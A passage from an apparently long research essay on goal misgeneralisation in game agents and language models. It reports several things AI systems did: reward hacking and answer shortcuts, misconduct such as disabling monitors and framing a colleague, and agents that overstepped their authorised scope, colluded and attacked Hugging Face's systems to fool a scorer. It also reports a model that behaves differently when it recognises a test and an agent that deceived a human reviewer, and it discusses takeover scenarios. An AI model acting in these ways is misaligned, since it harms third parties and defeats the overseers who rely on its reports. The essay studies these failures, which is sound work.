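In another game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which the original version places at random. Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which shows that agents can keep relying on a proxy even when it is sometimes wrong during training.

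Another agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line, choosing the gem 89% of the time (*n* = 102), excluding cases in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Location cannot explain this preference, because the yellow diagonal line the agent had trained on appeared in random places.

In the last of these games, an agent needs keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to collect every key. Test mazes reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of a run trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because they gave it more frequent feedback than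 chests.

### Agents that change their own situation

In these experiments, researchers caused the distribution shift by moving objects between training and testing, but Shah and colleagues showed that an agent's own success can also cause one. In their first example, an agent on a grid earns a point for each apple and loses one each time a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. Shields earn no points, so they are useless once the monsters are gone.

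Shah and colleagues trained one agent in runs of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, then tested it in runs of 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200. The 25-step agent still collected some apples, so its goal fell between the intended goal of favouring shields only when there are monsters and the proxy of always favouring them over apples.

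The second example has no separate test. An agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and it learns continuously in a world with room for ten trees. With *n* trees standing, the probability that a new one appears is

0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log(11),

but never less than one in a million. That is about 0.22 with five trees, 0.09 with one and almost zero with none. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always brought more reward. It then became good enough to cut down every tree, and a long period with almost no reward followed. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, it never recovered.

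Shah and colleagues treat all of the agent's past experience as training and each new moment as a test. On that view, "chop as fast as possible" was a proxy goal that worked until the agent became good at chopping. But an agent that has never seen trees run out may not know that they can, so the failure may reflect ignorance rather than a wrong goal. On either reading, continual learning can correct a mistake only if the agent can still gather useful experience afterwards.

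### An agent that followed a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues found another case in MEDAL-ADR, an agent that a different team had built to study how agents learn from others. It moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It gains reward for each correct sphere, loses reward for each wrong one, and can see the rewards it has received. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order but could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

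Shah and colleagues then gave the agent a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, doing far worse than if it had moved at random, even though it had all the information it needed to detect the problem. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it only got stuck.

Nothing in training rewarded the agent for following anyone, but the agent was also trained to predict where its partner was, which may have made the partner unusually prominent.

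### Goals left over from earlier training

Each of these studies reported a few striking failures, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked more generally how an agent's training history shapes what it pursues later. Their agents searched small mazes for an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, making 12 possible objects. The researchers first trained one agent on each object. They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second object, chosen from the eight that were red or black, which added 96 agents for a total of 108.

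To test the agents, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which brought the number of objects to 24, and put two objects in each maze. Each agent had 100 runs with each of the 276 possible pairs. Training had given the agents no reason to choose consistently between two unfamiliar objects.

To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

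1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. A single list of scores could not predict choices this well if agents often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

These scores came from each agent's own choices, so the 89.7% does not measure how well training history predicts behaviour. To measure that, Brown and Young fitted a second model to a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. Given only an agent's training history, the model correctly predicted the preferred object 87.7% or 79.0% of the time, depending on how they treated runs that reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct 77.3% or 71.7% of the time, which shows that earlier training also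 mattered.

Agents kept old goals after they were trained on new ones. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Old goals could also keep agents from fully learning new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross preferred red more strongly than before, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained on a cross from the start.

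A simplified version of the second model shows why. Suppose an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, all features are equally easy to learn, and training continues until the goal is worth 2. Each stage then splits the goal's remaining shortfall equally between its colour and its shape.

| Training so far | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
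| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the first stage, a red cross is already worth 1 because it is red, so the second stage can add only 1 more. The second stage does not lower the value of diamonds. In a maze with a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would choose the diamond, even though its most recent training used only a cross.

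Brown and Young trained each agent only once, using one kind of network and one task. Their results are good evidence that small agents can carry goals over from one stage of training to the next, but not that the same arithmetic would work for other networks or tasks.

### Colour or shape?

On average, shape influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent usually followed colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Brown and Young's result fits earlier findings that convolutional networks, which are commonly used to process images, tend to classify objects by shape.

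Individual features varied widely around the average. Crosses had by far the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. The gem test compared just one colour with one shape, and a thin diagonal line may be an unusually weak shape. The two studies also used different networks and images, and either difference could have changed the outcome. Training both kinds of network on the same objects would help separate these explanations. The results so far do not support a general rule that agents prefer colour to shape, or the reverse.

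### Attempted remedies

More varied training fixed the CoinRun agent and the shield collector, but in both cases the researchers already knew which feature to vary. The share of varied levels needed also differs between games. In CoinRun, 2% helped a lot, while *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that standard training in three similar maze games needed about 1% of levels to distinguish between the goals in one game and about 10% in the other two.

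Standard training can leave failures on rare levels uncorrected because it optimises the average score. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and following the proxy fails in one level in 1,000. This lowers the agent's average score by at most 0.001. Training may never correct the fault if it ends with the agent within 0.01 of the best possible average.

The 2025 paper instead concentrates training on levels where the agent has high regret (the best possible score minus the agent's own). An agent that follows a proxy has high regret in exactly the levels where the proxy fails, so the method keeps training it on those levels. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum also comes within 0.01 of the best average score for any mixture of the available levels.

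Real training only approximates this. In a maze game with cheese that was usually in a corner, every version of the method worked when 1% of levels were revealing. The strongest version worked in all three games at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level. In a game with keys and chests, it did worse than standard training when it had to estimate that score from experience. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels and a way to find or create them.

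Armstrong and colleagues tried to make an agent consider more than one goal. After ordinary CoinRun training, their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and received no rewards. A proprietary algorithm compared what the agent saw there with the training levels and produced two hypotheses about the reward, which amounted to "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". A person looked at one picture for each hypothesis and chose the coin. The agent then trained on its own estimate of that reward and got the coin in 71.7% of new levels. An agent that aimed for the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, got the coin in 65.4%. The method improved performance with minimal human help, but the agent had to visit the new kind of level before its test, and the method only works if it produces the right hypothesis.

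A language model can supply some of the missing feedback. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 to supervise the mouse that learns to go to a corner. The method has four steps:

1. Training pauses after two thirds of its length, and GPT-4 examines a sample of the agent's runs for ways in which its goal might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location.
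2. The agent runs in mazes with the cheese in random places, as GPT-4 suggested.
3. GPT-4 compares pairs of these runs and says which it prefers. A second model learns to predict its preferences.
4. The agent finishes its training in the original mazes, with this second model supplying the reward.

Nait El Barj and Sautory tried ten sizes of the region in which the cheese could appear during training. The method helped with seven of them. It made no difference with the other three, including the case where the cheese was always in the corner and the original mazes therefore contained nothing that could separate the two goals, whatever the reward. Supervising the agent took less skill than doing its task. GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, but it correctly judged whether a given route reached the cheese 77% of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time.

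Agents could also ask for help when they are unsure. Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent hand over to an expert whenever its choice of action was especially uncertain. This improved its results, but asking at random moments improved them more. The agent mostly asked after it had run past the coin and reached the right-hand wall, where it found no coin. A method that looked for unusual patterns in the agent's internal activity did about as well as asking at random. The agent may have no representation of the coin, in which case it could not detect that the coin had moved.

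### Were these agents built to fail?

One objection is that researchers set these agents up to fail. Shah and colleagues largely accept this, writing that they deliberately designed many of their examples, which therefore provide little evidence of how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice. However, researchers arranged more of the setup in some cases than in others.

| Case | Training | Test |
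|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end, as in the standard game | Coin moved by the researchers |
| Cheese, line and keys | Games altered by the researchers | Games altered again |
| Shields | Game written for the study | Longer runs of the same game |
| Trees | Game written for the study | No separate test |
| Misleading partner | Existing agent, trained for other research | New partner added by the researchers |

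The objection gives little reason to doubt that goal misgeneralisation exists. The agents received correct rewards and kept their skills but pursued a goal other than the intended one, and several teams reproduced the CoinRun result. The second premise of the sceptical argument, that nobody has observed either phenomenon, is therefore false for goal misgeneralisation as the 2022 papers define it. In CoinRun and the partner case, the researchers did not have to plant the proxy. CoinRun was built to test how well agents generalise, yet the coin was in the same place in every level.

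The objection is much stronger against any claim about how common the problem is. Researchers publish the games in which an agent fails, which does not show how many other games they could have altered without any effect. Shah and colleagues propose a better measurement, changing the features that never varied in training one at a time and counting how often the agent's goal turns out to be wrong. Brown and Young came closest to this systematic test, because they tried every pair of objects instead of looking for failures. But in most of their test mazes the agent had trained on neither object, so there was no right choice and their results do not give a failure rate.

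## Wrong goals in language models and deployed agents

In a game such as CoinRun, researchers know exactly what earned each point. A language model learns from text and then from many kinds of tasks and ratings, and few people outside the company that built it can check whether that feedback was correct. The evidence of wrong goals in language models therefore ranges from small experiments with known rewards to incidents at AI companies that keep much of their training secret.

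### Gopher and InstructGPT

Shah and colleagues found an early case in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher had to evaluate expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3, asking the user for any value it did not know. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknowns. They then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns. It handled one and three unknowns correctly, but it still asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and produced the answer, 8, only after the user had typed "6".

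The ten examples were all correct, and the prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Gopher could do the arithmetic. It was not simply copying the format of the examples, or it would have asked two questions every time. "Ask at least one question, then compute" describes its behaviour well, and nothing in the examples distinguished this goal from the intended one.

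The case meets Shah and colleagues' definition, but it is very mild. Gopher picked up the pattern from the prompt, without any change to its weights, so the behaviour would not carry over to a conversation without those examples. A person who had seen ten conversations that all began with a question might also think the question was required.

Shah and colleagues' other language-model case is InstructGPT. They could not tell whether its harmful answers came from goal misgeneralisation or from incorrect feedback. They suspected that the model had learned to be informative even when the information was harmful. If its raters had seen only harmless questions, this goal would have earned the same ratings as the intended goal of being helpful, truthful and harmless, and the failure would be goal misgeneralisation, as with the CoinRun agent. If the raters had given high ratings to informative answers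 to harmful questions, the feedback itself would have been wrong.

### When the right answer is always A

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a language-model counterpart to CoinRun. The researchers turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and used them to train ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Two versions of the training used the same questions and answers, but the correct answer was always option A in the first and could be in any position in the second. A model earned reward for choosing the correct letter and using the required format. Every reward was therefore correct, but in the first version a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

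On 135 new questions with the answers in random positions, many of the models trained on the first version kept choosing A. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, about the same score as always choosing A. After the shuffled training, the same model chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. The larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but size alone was not enough to prevent it, since Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, chose A 94% of the time.

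Some of the models could still do the mathematics. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, and some worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. One model explicitly rejected option A in its reasoning just before selecting it. The table shows how often a second language model judged that the reasoning supported the correct answer but the chosen option was wrong.

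| Model | Shuffled training | Answer always A | Answer always A, then 200 steps of shuffled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

A stricter check, which only looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, found fewer such cases. For the 3-billion-parameter model, for example, the rate was 19% instead of 66%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but both checks show a large increase.

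The habit also spread to questions unlike those in training. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B's share of A answers rose from 27% to 77%. Mishra and colleagues then asked it to choose between a harmful action and honest work. It chose the harmful action in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. They tested only one question, but swapping the options showed that the model was choosing the first option regardless of its content and had not come to prefer harm.

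That result also shows the weakness in calling this a wrong goal. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, the model may be a device following a fixed rule, not an agent. Shah and colleagues require a goal to involve some non-trivial task, and "choose A" is about as simple as a rule can be. The training may have encouraged such a rule, because in its first stage the models gave only a letter, with no reasoning. A model could have learned to choose A at that stage and kept doing so when it was later allowed to reason.

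The experiment is still valuable because it shows that entirely correct feedback can teach a language model the wrong behaviour, and that a model can keep an ability without using it to decide what to do. Both are hard to establish in larger systems. The experiment also shows that retraining can look more successful than it is. Two of the three retrained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

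### Policies planted in advance

Mishra and colleagues did not choose which shortcut each model would learn, although they made one available. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, went further and planted the wrong behaviour before reinforcement learning began. They took a small language model and a set of multiple-choice questions, and put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each question. The experiment had two stages:

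1. The model learned to imitate two characters in equal measure. "Alice" answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B. "Bob" does the opposite. The model began each answer with the name of the character it was playing.
2. The model then practised only on questions labelled A, with a reward for each correct answer.

By the end of the second stage, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Training on label B instead had the reverse effect.

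A short calculation explains why. Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of fixed policies, where policy *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and let *r*ᵢ be the average reward that policy earns on the training tasks. The weights come from adjustable numbers ηᵢ through the formula

*w*ᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ).

If training increases the average reward *R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ in small steps, each number changes at the rate

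dηᵢ/d*t* = *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*).

Policies that earn more than the average reward gain weight, and eventually only those with the highest reward remain. The equation does not depend on what a policy does outside the training tasks. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight gains more, because *w*ᵢ multiplies its gain, and the gap between them grows. Correct feedback alone could therefore make a model that already leans slightly towards a proxy follow it more strongly.

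Barzdukas and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models and other pairs of characters. In one variation, instead of refusing, a character chose the letter after the correct one, which requires knowing the correct answer. Performance under the untrained label still got worse, so a loss of ability cannot explain the result. They also built a model whose behaviour depended on the year mentioned in a task. After training on 2025 tasks, it underperformed on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027 tasks. Developers who hope to correct a model by retraining it regularly after release could face the same problem, with each round correcting only its behaviour on tasks from past years.

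These experiments do not show how often such failures occur naturally. Barzdukas and colleagues call their construction deliberately simple and don't expect it to closely resemble natural failures. The rewards in the second stage were correct, but the first stage had taught the model to refuse half the questions. Training on a narrow set of tasks therefore selected the unwanted behaviour from what the model had already learned.

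### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that a model which learned to exploit flawed coding tests also began to misbehave in other ways. The cheating itself is specification gaming, because the tests rewarded programs that did not work.

The spread to other misconduct is harder to explain. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the tests from that study. In one, the model could disable the systems that monitor it, and in the other it could frame a human colleague and gain more power over company resources. No coding test rewards framing a colleague, so a model that becomes more willing to do so must have generalised from the cheating.

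Many policies would have earned the same rewards in such training. One exploits faulty coding tests and behaves well everywhere else, another tries to get high scores by any means, and a third treats all rules as optional. If the model learns one of the broader policies, both the reward and the model's generalisation are flawed. But the standard definitions of goal misgeneralisation require correct feedback, and the feedback here was wrong, so the case is better described as specification gaming with harmful generalisation.

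It is also doubtful whether the misconduct serves a new goal. Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned three models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, and then asked each one "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave many different answers, often false ones. They also became little better than chance at telling their own writing from another model's. Tagade and colleagues conclude that this kind of training destabilises a model's usual character rather than replacing it with a coherent malicious one.

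The damage was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences raised its average score on a misalignment scale from 0.03 to 0.49. A second round of fine-tuning lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08, whether the training data was correct medical advice, correct financial advice, general knowledge questions or practice at recognising the model's own summaries. This suggests that the model had not acquired a firmly held goal, which would probably have survived training on general knowledge.

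This explanation may not apply to MacDiarmid and colleagues' model. Tagade and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples, not to earn rewards on coding tests. Their closest dataset was insecure code. After training on it, GPT-4.1 mostly described itself normally but could no longer recognise its own writing. To tell whether the misconduct comes from a general drive for high scores or a damaged character, researchers could check whether it stops when it would lower the model's score.

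### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

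The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves it succeeded. The instructions forbade any other method, but some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

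The agents soon found a way to work out their flags without solving the tasks. They believed this would not be enough because they had read that the test's scorer checks how an agent obtained its flag. Much of what they did next was an attempt to fool that check. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify why 100 agents had joined the attack during its busiest hour, based on the agents' written reasoning and allowing several reasons per agent.

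| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities arose | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

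About 60 of the 100 agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two aims were often hard to tell apart and that they did not check the classifications in detail.

Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

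The agents' behaviour cannot be put down to simple confusion about the rules, then, but the investigation had important limits:

- Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits, and substantially revised their findings after each return.
- They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.
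- They could not run experiments on the internal model that was mainly responsible.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from cases they mention, it removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.
- How the behaviour arose in training was outside the scope of the investigation.

The last limit matters most for goal misgeneralisation, because the definition depends on what training rewarded.

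### Was "satisfy the scorer" the goal that training rewarded?

The agents' behaviour fits the goal "satisfy the scorer" better than "do the task". On most tasks the two goals lead to the same actions, because doing the task well is the usual way to get a good score. When a task is impossible, an agent trying to do it as intended would have to report that it could not, while an agent trying to satisfy the scorer would look for another way to pass.

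According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, training had sometimes rewarded cheating, so this is a weaker example of a proxy goal than it would be if all the tasks had been solvable and the scorers reliable. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself extra privileges, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model.

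To that extent, training rewarded satisfying the scorer, and the failure was specification gaming. The same would have been true of the CoinRun agent if the game had sometimes given it ten points for touching the wall. OpenAI has not published how often cheating earned a reward, so nobody outside the company can say whether a few such rewards taught the agents to cheat or merely strengthened a tendency they already had.

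Two features of the incident are harder to trace to wrong rewards. The first is the communication between agents. OpenAI trains some agents to work together through an official tool, and it believes that agents without this tool generalised from that training and improvised their own channels. This step resembles goal misgeneralisation, because collaboration was useful and allowed in the original setting. But the improvised channels were later rewarded in training too, which makes it hard to separate misgeneralisation from wrong rewards as a cause.

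Some agents also put the group ahead of their own scores. They ran risky experiments that could ruin their own attempts but might give the others information about the scorer. Some believed they had already lost any chance of passing, so they may have had little to lose. Others may have treated messages from fellow agents as instructions. Still, the goal of maximising their own scores does not fully describe what these agents did.

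The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. Any agent that had worked out its flag could have submitted it without the attack. The agents were mistaken about how to get a high score, but this does not show that they had some other goal.

The definitions from 2022 do not settle whether the incident counts as goal misgeneralisation. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a system must be capable of the intended task. No agent could complete an impossible task, but every agent could have stopped and reported the problem. The incident therefore meets this condition only if the intended goal was "solve the task within the rules, or say that you can't". OpenAI surely wanted this, but its scorer gave no credit for an honest report of failure.

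A more direct way to find out whether a model cares about its grader is to change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this with several training checkpoints of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred a certain coding style and the developers preferred the opposite. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. They then measured

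grader gap = share of programs in that style when the grader prefers it − share when the developers prefer it.

If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in favour of the grader. A model that disregarded both parties' preferences would have a gap of about zero, however often it used the style. The method also passed a test on a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat. That model's gap for one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

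For o3, the gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the corresponding gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, stayed close to zero. The effect also appeared outside coding style. In one test, a model promised not to use a forbidden tool and then found it could not finish its task without the tool. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended strongly on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early checkpoint's behaviour depended on this much less.

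These checkpoints came from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training, and o3 did not take part in the Hugging Face incident. The experiment nonetheless makes it more plausible that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue its grader's approval. Whether that counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on what the grader rewarded. If it rewarded only good work, approval was a proxy that could fail once nobody was grading. If it also rewarded cheating, the model learned what it was trained to do, which is not misgeneralisation. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish these cases, because it measures a model's current behaviour and not how the model acquired it.

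### A later test of overreach

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the company's products, and that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did so in the test.

This is a large improvement on the problem that the test measures, but it is hard to tell how far the improvement extends. Sol accounted for only a small share of the agents in the incident, and OpenAI did not publish a result for the internal model. Other measures improved less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. On a test of safety in computer use, Astra's rate of bad outcomes was 2.4%, down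 from 22.0%.

Astra may also have recognised the test. The news outlet Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than Sol did, and that Apollo Research, which had early access to the model, thought this made its own tests less useful. A model that had learned to stay within its authority and a model that had learned to behave well in tests would both score zero. Telling them apart would require observing Astra in situations that it takes for ordinary work. Reading the reasoning it writes before it acts may not be enough, because that reasoning can omit motives. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

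### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by how well they fit the definition of goal misgeneralisation. A case is clear if the feedback was correct and the model kept its abilities but used them to pursue another goal. It is partial if one of these conditions is in doubt, and undetermined if too little is known about the training.

| Case | Was the feedback correct? | Main difficulty | Result |
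|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher's needless questions | Yes | The model learned the habit from a prompt, and it was harmless | Clear |
| Choosing option A | Yes | "Choose A" may be a fixed rule and not a goal | Partial |
| Alice and Bob | Yes in the second stage | Researchers planted the unwanted behaviour | Partial |
| Cheating on coding tests that spread to other misconduct | No | The spread involves generalisation, but from a wrong reward | Other failure: specification gaming |
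| InstructGPT's harmful answers | Unknown | Raters may have preferred such answers | Undetermined |
| o3's preference for its grader | Unknown | The grader may have rewarded cheating | Undetermined |
| Hugging Face incident | Not always | Training rewarded some cheating, but this may not explain everything the agents did | Undetermined, with some specification gaming |

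## Which takeover scenarios depend on either phenomenon

A takeover requires powerful AI systems and something that turns their power against people. Recursive self-improvement could produce that power and goal misgeneralisation could cause the conflict, but both the power and the conflict could have other sources. A takeover scenario can therefore depend on neither phenomenon, contrary to the premise of the sceptical argument.

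### Four kinds of scenario

In the oldest kind of scenario, a single system gains ability so quickly that nobody can catch up with it or stop it. Yudkowsky defended this possibility, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made it widely known. The speed normally comes from recursive self-improvement, although Bostrom also considered a "hardware overhang", in which ability jumps because better software can use plenty of computing power that already exists. The scenario also requires the system to have a wrong goal, but this need not result from goal misgeneralisation, since programmers could have written down the wrong goal by hand.

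A newer kind of scenario involves a company rather than a single AI system. In *AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a company's AI systems reach the level of human experts in early 2027 and automate its AI research, which leads to superintelligence by the end of the year. One model, Agent-4, has goals opposed to the company's but pretends to comply, and it prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. The scenario depends on recursive self-improvement, at least in the broad sense that a company uses its AI systems to develop better ones. Misaligned goals are a separate assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* treats misalignment as conditional, and in one of the scenario's endings a committee keeps control of its superintelligence and mostly uses it well.

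In 2019, Paul Christiano thought AI would probably not go wrong through a sudden takeover. His essay *What failure looks like* describes a gradual failure in two parts. In the first, people use AI to get more and more of what they can measure, which is not quite what they want. *Sam Clarke's Shortform* gives the example of training systems to "maximise positive feedback from your operator". Such systems gradually take on more of the work of running companies, factories and law enforcement, and at first most people become much richer. This part requires neither goal misgeneralisation, because the reward itself is wrong, nor recursive self-improvement, because AI can improve at an ordinary pace.

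In the second part of Christiano's essay, training produces patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence and eventually dominate a system. This is goal misgeneralisation if the feedback was correct and the system behaved well only to gain influence. But flawed rewards could produce the same behaviour, and the scenario does not require recursive self-improvement.

People could also seize power with AI that obeys them. A chief executive might secretly make the company's models loyal to one person, then use them to take over a government. The plan would fail if the models had goals of their own, so it depends on AI doing what its user wants. Recursive self-improvement could help by putting one company far ahead of its rivals, but a lead the plotters had bought might be enough.

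| Scenario | Needs recursive self-improvement? | Needs goal misgeneralisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid intelligence explosion | Yes, in its usual form | No, a wrong reward is enough |
| Automated AI research at a company | Yes, in the broad sense | No, a wrong reward is enough |
| Gradual loss of control, through measurable proxies | No | No |
| Gradual loss of control, through influence-seeking | No | No, but it is a likely cause |
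| People seizing power with obedient AI | No, but it would help | No |

The first premise is therefore false as a general claim. It is partly right about the fast scenarios, which would be much less convincing if recursive self-improvement were impossible. El Louadi criticised warnings of that kind. Defenders of the premise could also exclude the last scenario because it leaves people, not AI systems, in charge. The gradual scenario through measurable proxies would still be a counterexample.

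### Wrong rewards and ordinary investment

Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* distinguishes two sources of wrong goals: "problems with proxies", which lead to specification gaming, and "problems with search", which lead to goal misgeneralisation. In one of his examples of a bad proxy, engineers used human feedback to train a robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand learned to move so that it only looked to the human as if it was grasping.

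A system with a wrong goal from either source could come into conflict with people. Attempts to correct the system can also fail because it learns a proxy for the intended behaviour. Carlsmith points out that developers who penalise a model for lying may teach it only to avoid lies they would detect.

Christiano's recent warnings depend on training that rewards the wrong thing. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports on the Hinton Lectures, which Christiano gave in Toronto in November. The speakers worried most that training rewards high scores rather than real help, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When a human blocked it, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the code was reasonable. This single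 case shows that a model can deceive people while pursuing a task, but it does not show how often models do so or what training had rewarded.

Power can also come from more chips, data and staff. Growing investment could keep ability doubling at a steady pace even without feedback. In the growth model, a thousandfold gain would then take nearly seven years longer than with *k* = 0.7, giving people more time to notice problems and respond.

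Carlsmith does not assume recursive self-improvement. He separates it from four other ideas that people often combine with it: very fast progress, progress that breaks with past trends, progress that leaves one group far ahead, and an AI-driven intelligence explosion. For instance, progress could be fast without any feedback, or follow past trends and still reach a dangerous level. He thinks all five would affect the risk, but that serious danger could arise without any of them.

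### Carlsmith's argument

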